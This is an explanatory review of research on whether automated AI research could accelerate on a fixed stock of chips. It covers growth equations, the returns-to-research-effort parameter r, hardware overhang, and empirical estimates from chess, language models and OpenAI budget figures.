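# How the hardware available at the start of an intelligence explosion limits AI research acceleration

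## How hardware enters the research feedback loop

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months. How far it could go depends partly on hardware. The hardware base is the stock of chips, memory and networking available to AI developers when AI begins to do most AI research. Because chip factories and data centres take years to build, this stock would be nearly all the hardware that the new AI researchers had to work with early in an explosion. The question now has practical importance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by academics and by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the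 companies that build them.

Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI system that does research as well as a person. If the copies find a way to run the system with half the calculation, the same chips can run 2,000 copies. Those copies look for further savings, and each saving lets the chips run more copies. If better software can keep this loop accelerating while hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Researchers call the amount of calculation that hardware delivers compute, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance, so doubling it halves the compute needed.

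Research also gets harder as easy ideas run out, which works against the feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, so a lone researcher needs two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need 3 months and then four need 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and the pace keeps rising. Progress therefore speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

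### Why hold hardware fixed

Hardware can improve in quality, when each chip calculates faster, carries more memory or exchanges data faster with its neighbours, or grow in quantity, when developers install more chips. Each kind of growth has its own feedback loop, as does software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements backed by qualitative argument. By these estimates, the software loop is the least likely to sustain acceleration by itself, but it is also the fastest because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can use a better AI system for research almost at once, while new hardware requires manufacturing and construction.

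In reality, hardware would keep growing, and the feedback loops would reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models research sectors that speed up each other's progress and an economy whose output funds more research. Its simple simulation reaches explosive growth within six years if AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Holding hardware fixed is therefore a deliberately hard test. If software progress still accelerates under that assumption, a shortage of chips cannot be what prevents an explosion.

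### Three uses for the same chips

AI research needs hardware for running the AI researchers, for carrying out their experiments and for training the models that replace them.

Developers can use compute to supply research labour by running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, a single leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided the systems need about as much compute to run as today's do. Such companies now employ thousands. The first expert-level systems may need more compute than this estimate assumes. Forethought notes that an early system might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would reduce the compute needed.

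Researchers find out whether an idea works by running experiments, most of which consist of training or testing a model with some change and comparing the result. AI developers often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Training a new top model is a much larger single job, which can occupy a data centre for three months or more. The developer can then use the same chips to run copies of the finished model.

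Each hour of a chip's time can go to only one use, whether running AI researchers, running experiments or training AI systems. Models of the feedback loop differ in which of these uses they include. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves open how a developer would best divide its chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute for each use as a separate input, any one of which could become the bottleneck.

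Efficiency can also improve at different rates for training models and for running them. For large language models, the estimates that Forethought collected imply that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought assumed 6 months for both, roughly midway between the two estimates. The distinction matters because more efficient training does not by itself add AI researchers, so the developer has to use the saved compute to train a model that is better or costs less to run.

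### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it carries over to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is research labour, and the constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

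The exponent λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, describes crowding, the loss of productivity when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ = 0.5.

The exponent β (beta), which is greater than zero, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In an example from Tadepalli, AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the next improvement takes more effort. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, this rate falls by a factor of 2^β every time efficiency doubles, so steady progress requires an ever larger workforce.

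Full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers, changes where L comes from. The number of AI researchers is now the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they run:

L = C · A

Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute, which in this setting Tadepalli measures in researcher-equivalents. Substituting it into the equation gives

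dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a proportional growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Efficiency now enters twice, pushing the growth rate up through the larger workforce (λ) and down through the scarcity of ideas (β). If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress slows.

The ratio of the two exponents is the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates only when r exceeds 1. The ratio also has a concrete meaning: it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, provided that both grow steadily. This lets researchers estimate it from the record of human research, before any AI system has taken over, and published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. That number exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases, but the two quantities are otherwise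 different.)

Cunningham and colleagues generalize the condition. They add up every route by which higher efficiency helps produce further gains, and find that progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%. They let the strength of each route change over time, which matters once some input runs short.

The equation L = C · A makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that there are no tasks only people can do. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that, besides meeting the condition on efficiency, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from holding back overall progress. Second, the equation describes AI researchers that become more numerous and need less compute to run, but do not become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work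 on raising their own intelligence.

### A worked example

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 6 months. Six months is cautious because it assumes no jump in speed when the AI researchers arrive. If r = 1.25, then β = 0.8, and each doubling needs 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long as the last. If r = 0.8, then β = 1.25, and each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long.

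| | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 28.5 months |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 148 months |
| All ten, with twice the hardware | 17 months | 74 months |

In the r = 1.25 column, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even an endless series of them adds up to a finite total of about 46 months. The curve of efficiency against time therefore has a vertical asymptote at that date, meaning that efficiency grows without bound as the date approaches. In the r = 0.8 column, each doubling takes longer than the last, so efficiency still passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it grows without bound.

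Cunningham and colleagues use the name "intelligence explosion" only for growth with a vertical asymptote, but growth can accelerate without one. In the growth equation above, any r greater than 1 produces an asymptote, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of equations that raise A to a fixed power. If dA/dt equals A times its logarithm, for instance, the growth rate rises forever and A remains finite at every date.

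Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation must stop being accurate before the date of the asymptote, and it could fail in at least two ways. Efficiency could have a horizontal asymptote, a level it approaches but never exceeds. Or the growth rate could stop rising, without any limit on the level efficiency can reach.

The r = 1.25 case shows how a limit on the growth rate differs from a limit on the level of efficiency. If efficiency can never double faster than once every 1.5 months, the pace it would reach after ten doublings, growth is exponential from month 35 onwards. In month 46, when the uncapped equation reaches infinity, efficiency is roughly 200,000 times its starting level and still rising. If efficiency can instead never exceed 1,000 times its starting level, progress may be very fast for most of the way to that ceiling, but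 it stops there. In Ord's view, progress could plausibly meet both limits, with the growth rate climbing as AI takes over the research, settling at some high constant value, and then falling as efficiency nears its ceiling.

### Where the hardware base could decide the outcome

The last row of the table shows the main result for hardware: a developer with ten times the chips gets a faster explosion or a faster fizzle, but the extra chips don't determine which. This is because the hardware base, C, appears in the growth rate only as the multiplier C^λ. With λ = 1, doubling C halves every time in the table and brings the vertical asymptote forward from month 46 to month 23, but each doubling in the table still takes 0.87 times as long as the last. In the r = 0.8 column, twice the hardware also doubles the speed, but each doubling still takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

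That conclusion holds as long as the equation holds with constant exponents, AI labour is the only input, and efficiency and speed have no limits. If one of these assumptions fails, the amount of hardware can determine whether progress accelerates or how far it goes. The assumptions could fail in four main ways.

Returns to research effort may depend on hardware. The historical estimates of r come from a period when developers' compute grew every year. Forethought suggests that researchers may have been finding easy gains at each new scale by inventing methods that only work on models larger than any trained before. If so, β would be higher on a fixed hardware base than the historical record suggests, and r could fall from above 1 to below 1. Crowding could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the standard assumption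 that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, regardless of how many there already are. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r falls with it. A larger hardware base would reach this problem at a lower level of efficiency because it runs more researchers from the start.

A second possibility is that thought cannot replace experiments. The equation treats research as pure labour. If each new idea needs a test on real hardware, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of experiments may achieve little more than a thousand researchers would. The hardware base then imposes a speed cap, a maximum pace that adding AI researchers cannot raise. Efficiency gains counteract this limit by reducing the compute needed to train a test model of a given quality, but whether they are enough depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small models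 suffice, the same chips can run a growing number of tests, but if a test is informative only at some fixed fraction of the frontier training run (the largest run by a leading developer at the time), the number of tests does not change. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed.

Efficiency may also have a limit. A given set of chips presumably has some best possible software, and Forethought reasons that r must fall to zero as research approaches it, whatever r's starting value. Nobody knows how far this limit lies above the efficiency of the first fully automated AI researchers, or how gradually r would decline on the way. The hardware base also affects the level an explosion finally reaches. Effective compute at the end equals C multiplied by the highest attainable A, so doubling the chips doubles the final workforce, even if A rises along the same path.

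Finally, training may take a minimum time. In the equation, every small gain feeds back into research instantly, but in practice some gains arrive only with the next trained model. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if this time shrinks quickly towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, no finite improvement per round can produce an asymptote. If each round also multiplies efficiency by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. A fourfold gain every three months, for example, would be 256-fold a year. Growth could still accelerate if the gain per round kept increasing, but without reaching an asymptote.

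More chips can shorten a training run of a given size, so the hardware base partly determines where the floor lies. Software also affects it. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, they might cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Ord accepts that generation times could fall greatly in this way, but expects them to stop falling eventually, because each kind of improvement seems to take some minimum time. Some parts of the loop, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model, already take seconds, but he expects gains from these alone to run out soon unless the model also improves.

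## 1965 to 2014: the case that more hardware means a faster takeoff

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates any attempt to estimate how much hardware one would need. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

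Good treated hardware as a cost rather than a limit. He guessed that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He thought that once a machine matched an ordinary human mind, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a successor that was both larger and far more economical. He didn't consider in either text how long the larger machine would take to build, or how far the first one could get on the hardware it already had.

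### Faster computers that design faster computers

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the idea into a model in which AI systems speed up the improvement of hardware. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. R is yearly spending on hardware for AI computer scientists, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. A larger community lowers the cost of computing faster, and cheaper computing lets the same budget add more AI computer scientists each year.

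For any positive budget, c reaches infinity at a finite date, and a smaller budget only delays that date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community (R = 1), the date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. With no budget, c stays at 1, because Solomonoff's AI workforce grows only when someone buys more machines.

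Solomonoff put the cost of hardware equal to one human brain at $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring their cost down to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on would reach the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He expected the equations to break down before that, but thought the community could well grow a hundredfold in the meantime. He also recognized that this forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which until then had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

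A simpler version from 1996, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) quotes, assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience time. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

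Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power by some factor. When humans alone add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as it does under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When computers add knowledge too, in proportion to their power V, the equation becomes

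dV/dt = V (1 + V)

where the 1 stands for the human contribution. At first V is tiny and growth looks like ordinary Moore's law. From the moment when computers contribute as much as humans (V = 1), the equation takes only one more of the old doubling times to reach infinity.

Moravec conceded that his assumption about knowledge was too optimistic, since new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their benefits. But he still found a vertical asymptote under weaker assumptions. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that if a quantity x grows at the rate x^p, any exponent p above 1 produces an asymptote. With p = 2 it comes at time 1, and with p = 1.1 it comes at time 10. The threshold p = 1 corresponds to r = 1 in the growth equation.

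Moravec's "knowledge" included algorithms that get the same result with half the calculation, as well as better circuits and chip designs. If the hardware is fixed, only the algorithms can still improve, and neither his equations nor Solomonoff's show whether better algorithms alone would be enough.

### Why a late arrival would be faster

In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked how much hardware would be waiting when the first human-level AI arrived. They started from a forecast that Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff and others: computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within decades, and the software for human-level AI will follow within about twenty years. Critics had mostly attacked the second step, because good hardware does not tell anyone how to program a mind. Shulman and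 Sandberg worked out what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, set out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs enough hardware and the right software, and it arrives when the later of the two is ready.
2. Once it exists, the intellectual work it can do depends on how much hardware it gets. More hardware can mean more copies, faster copies or more powerful ones.
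3. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left over for further copies, so at first an explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows.
4. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, there is enough hardware to run many copies at once.
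5. An early arrival should therefore lead to a slower takeoff (the rise from human-level AI to something far more capable), and a late arrival to a sudden one.

Sandberg argued that software could be the last obstacle. Computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The Singularity Institute, a research organization concerned with the risks of an intelligence explosion, also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem.

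An early arrival would also be more predictable, because it would follow hardware trends that anyone can chart in advance. A missing insight could turn up with almost no warning after decades of disappointing results. Sandberg feared that societies would then be unprepared and that developers racing to be first would neglect safety.

To isolate the effect of hardware, the table compares the same program arriving on two hardware bases, one a thousand times as large as the other. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, about 20 years separate them. The smaller base can run 10 copies, each doing the work of one researcher, and the larger can run 10,000. Both cases assume that 1,000 human researchers would need 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency. The table leaves out the additional copies that could run as efficiency improves. As before, λ is the crowding exponent.

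| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 10 | 10,000 |
| All researchers | 1,010 | 11,000 |
| Next doubling of efficiency, λ = 1 | 11.9 months | 1.1 months |
| Next doubling of efficiency, λ = 0.5 | 11.9 months | 3.6 months |

On the smaller base, the arrival of AI researchers changes little at first. Running 10,000 copies would require a thousandfold gain from hardware and efficiency combined. If efficiency continues to double every year and hardware every two years, this gain would take six to seven years, or somewhat less as the AI researchers begin to contribute.

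In the growth equation, though, a larger hardware base changes only the speed of progress. If r is below 1, AI that arrives late makes progress suddenly speed up and then slow down. Shulman and Sandberg's argument is therefore about how abrupt an explosion would be if one happens.

Two parts of the argument are also in tension. One reason Sandberg gives for software arriving late is that research is hard to do in parallel, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. But 10,000 AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Developers could avoid some of it by running fewer copies at higher speed, although faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time.

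The situation in step 4 is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as already having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software to run them is developed. In the opposite case, the first system is so expensive to run that such systems stay rare for a while. The article *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) uses the term "computing overhang" and describes AI systems spreading across existing hardware until they outnumber people.

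### Bostrom's formula and the record of Moore's law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general account of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because developers can improve the system just by running it on more or faster chips. The more intelligent system can then do more of the work of improving itself, which raises optimization power.

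Spare hardware can lower recalcitrance only until it runs out. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, called overhangs one-off events and suspected that developers had already used them up. The commenter concluded that the case for a fast takeoff had to depend on a huge rise in optimization power.

Bostrom's own example does rest on such a rise. David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence in the example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow from Moravec's equation, with intelligence in place of computing power. In the example, human effort is constant, the AI system's effort starts equal to it and rises in proportion to intelligence, and humans by themselves had achieved a doubling time of 18 months.

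This requires recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, to fall as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by another unit. Bostrom drew support for this from history. If AI capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while the effort behind it stays constant, each unit of improvement must be getting easier.

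Thorstad objects that the effort did not stay constant. He cites an economic study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips kept improving steadily because companies put more and more labour and capital into research, so the record does not show constant returns to effort. Thorstad adds that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, if it has not ended already, because chip plants are growing more expensive and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

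The eighteenfold increase in research effort refutes Bostrom's premise, but does not by itself rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of hardware, far more than the one the growth equation requires for an explosion. If research effort rose in proportion to computing power and these returns persisted, computing power would grow at a rate proportional to its 1.8th power. Bostrom's assumption gives the 2nd power, and both exponents are above Moravec's threshold of 1.

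Thorstad's other argument is a stronger objection to Bostrom's model. He points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If research effort also grew only linearly as computing power grew exponentially, hardware progress would eventually slow, even with the returns just calculated.

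The overhang argument can avoid this problem because it doesn't need any single AI system to become more intelligent. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The argument then depends on how much the additional researchers achieve, which is determined by the returns to research effort, r. When hardware is fixed, r depends on progress in software, so the figure of five for chips, which measures progress in making hardware, cannot be used for it.

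### Hardware for training and hardware for copies

Shulman and Sandberg wrote before developers began training their leading models on nearly all the hardware they could assemble, a practice that removes one kind of overhang and creates another.

An overhang in training hardware would let a developer with a promising new method immediately start a training run much larger than any before. If the frontier training run already uses nearly all the available chips, the next one can be larger only if developers get more chips or train for longer. Better algorithms can still get more out of the same chips, but the lack of a large idle reserve makes the situation resemble Sandberg's early arrival, in which the speed of progress depends on how fast hardware grows.

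Training a model, however, takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Suppose a training run uses 10^27 FLOP over 100 days, or about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP per second to work at the speed of a human researcher, the same chips can run about 116,000 copies as soon as training ends, provided the developer keeps none back for experiments or further training. Sandberg expected that running the first human-level AI would take up most of the hardware its developers could afford. If training sets the hardware requirement instead, developers could run many copies of an AI system even if they built it as early as hardware permits.

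The size of that workforce depends on how much compute each copy needs. If the model has to think a thousand times as long to match a human researcher, the chips in the example can run only 116 copies, which is close to the slow start that Sandberg described. If the model arrived later, there would be more chips to run copies on, so more hardware still means a faster start, but the start no longer has to be slow if the model arrives early.

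## 2023 to 2025: returns to research effort when hardware is fixed

In 2023 Tom Davidson replaced the short equations of earlier writers with a simulation of AI development and the economy around it. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he assumed that AI capabilities rise continuously as developers put more compute into training, and that existing algorithms could reach human-level AI with enough compute. His main guess for the amount needed was 10^36 FLOP. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy calculates the length of a takeoff by dividing the capability gap between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them by the average speed of crossing it. He estimated that speed by simulating software research, hardware research and rising spending on training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the headline forecast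 as about three years to cross the gap, and significantly superhuman AI within another year.

Software, hardware and spending grow together in this simulation, so the three-year figure does not measure how fast software could improve by itself. With hardware fixed, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r. From 2024, several researchers tried to estimate r using the record of human research.

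### Estimating r from past progress

The simplest method is a division. In the growth equation, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if the rising difficulty of finding ideas exactly offsets the growth in research effort. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_I the growth rate of research inputs, this means that β × g_A = λ × g_I, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

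Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input works only if both quantities have been growing steadily, and in computer chess it gives a badly wrong answer. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program frequently updated since 2013, in *Estimating Idea Production*. They converted each gain in playing strength into an equivalent reduction in compute, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the division gives an r of 2.4.

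Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. They allowed for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fit gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If that value is right, 23% more testing each year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, a third of the recorded pace. Simple division gives a higher r because it assumes the recorded pace is permanent.

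The chess figure is also closer to a return on compute than a return on labour, because the input is the number of tests that computers ran rather than the number of people who proposed them. Causation may also run partly the other way, since contributors may have run more tests when Stockfish was improving quickly.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each, too little data to fit the equation. They started from a broad assumption about r (a 90% chance that it lies between 0.03 and 37) and updated it using that rate and the number of authors publishing in the field. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, applied the same method to language models, with the number of papers as the input, and repeated the analysis for computer vision. The table lists the five estimates by Erdil and colleagues first, then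 the two from 2025. All ranges except the one for chess are 90% intervals.

| Software | Research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
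| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, 2025 estimate | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant case, and their whole interval lies above 1. But the number of papers is a weak measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which language models use but which owe much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, as well as much of what AI companies do, since training models produces few papers. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up that growth.

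Another warning sign is that the median λ in the 2024 estimates for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio λ/β is still reasonably accurate even though the data cannot determine either exponent by itself.

Other models nonetheless used these figures. *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation affects the economy, uses an r of 1.25 for software based on the 2024 estimates, and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the exponent for the scarcity of ideas.

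In March 2025 Forethought published a broader estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson, who considered algorithms of every kind as well as the estimates from 2024. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this figure. They also allowed for gains that measurements of training efficiency leave out: improvements made after training and methods that let a model run faster could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4, before any correction for hardware.

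### How much of the credit belongs to hardware

Nearly all of this progress took place while researchers had more compute every year. This let them run more and larger experiments, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute. The two effects are hard to separate statistically because quantities that all grow exponentially rise together whether or not one causes another.

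Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem in a simpler case, US productivity from 1948 to 2014. The number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data provided about as much information as three independent observations. A standard test could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

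Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made rough estimates for language models. The number of staff working on them had been tripling each year, but he counted this as a doubling of labour because average quality had fallen. He then reduced the doubling to a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, to allow for crowding. Over the same period, hardware grew about fourfold a year and efficiency grew three- to fourfold.

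Two extreme explanations fit these numbers equally well. One is that the 1.6-fold increase in labour caused the entire 3.5-fold increase in efficiency. Each doubling of labour would then yield about 2.7 doublings of efficiency, enough for a rapid explosion on fixed hardware. The other is that additional hardware caused the entire increase, in which case the return to extra labour on fixed hardware is zero.

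To explore the ground between these readings, one can treat research effort as a mixture of labour L and compute for experiments K:

I = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponent ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, is compute's share: 1% more compute raises research effort by ε%. The growth of research effort is then a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and labour, so that

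r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1−ε) g_L)

When hardware stops growing, only labour can still increase, and doubling it multiplies research effort by just 2^(1−ε). Progress therefore accelerates only if (1−ε) × r is greater than 1. A larger ε lowers this product in two ways. It reduces how much extra labour adds to future research effort, and, because compute grew faster than labour, it implies that past progress took more research effort, which lowers r.

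Greenblatt estimated ε by asking how much more slowly researchers would work with a tenth of their compute. He guessed, partly from poll questions, that they would slow down by a factor of 2.5, which makes ε about 0.4. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, r is 1.5 and the return to labour alone is 0.9. If efficiency grows fourfold, the return to labour alone is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. Greenblatt's first calculation came out well above the threshold, but a reader found a mistake in it and derived the version given here, which Greenblatt thought correct.

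Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025:

- Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold.
- The number of staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
- Training efficiency for language models grew at a rate of 1.1, or threefold.
- Compute's share was about 0.67.

Compute's share comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on compute for research, so compute was 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, including the value of their shares, and using a broader definition of research raises the figure to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two figures. In a competitive market, a company's spending on an input should match that input's marginal contribution.

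Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, about half the estimate based on papers. On fixed hardware, r falls to a third of this, about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also divide their estimates based on papers by three, which lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07. On these numbers, an explosion becomes unlikely but not impossible.

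The next table shows the return to labour on fixed hardware for different values of compute's share. The middle column uses Greenblatt's growth rates, with efficiency rising 3.5-fold a year, and the right-hand column uses the growth rates for OpenAI.

| Compute's share (ε) | Labour up 1.6-fold a year | Labour up 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
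| 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An explosion requires ε to be below about 0.36 in the middle column and below about 0.16 in the right-hand column. Much of the difference comes from how each calculation counts labour. Ho and Whitfill used the number of staff, while Greenblatt reduced that number to account for quality and the difficulty of working in parallel. Davidson would reduce it further, using an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.7. Labour would then have grown only 1.3-fold a year, and the return at ε = 0.4 would rise from 0.90 to 1.04. Greenblatt finds this penalty hard to believe for large changes in staff numbers, because it implies that a thousand average researchers are equal to one working 16 times as fast. He accepts that it might hold for smaller changes.

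The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements to every part of an AI system are counted. In the OpenAI calculation, this rate would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0, but the return to labour alone would still be only 0.66. A higher return to labour would also require a smaller compute share. Tadepalli later estimated the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and found that existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

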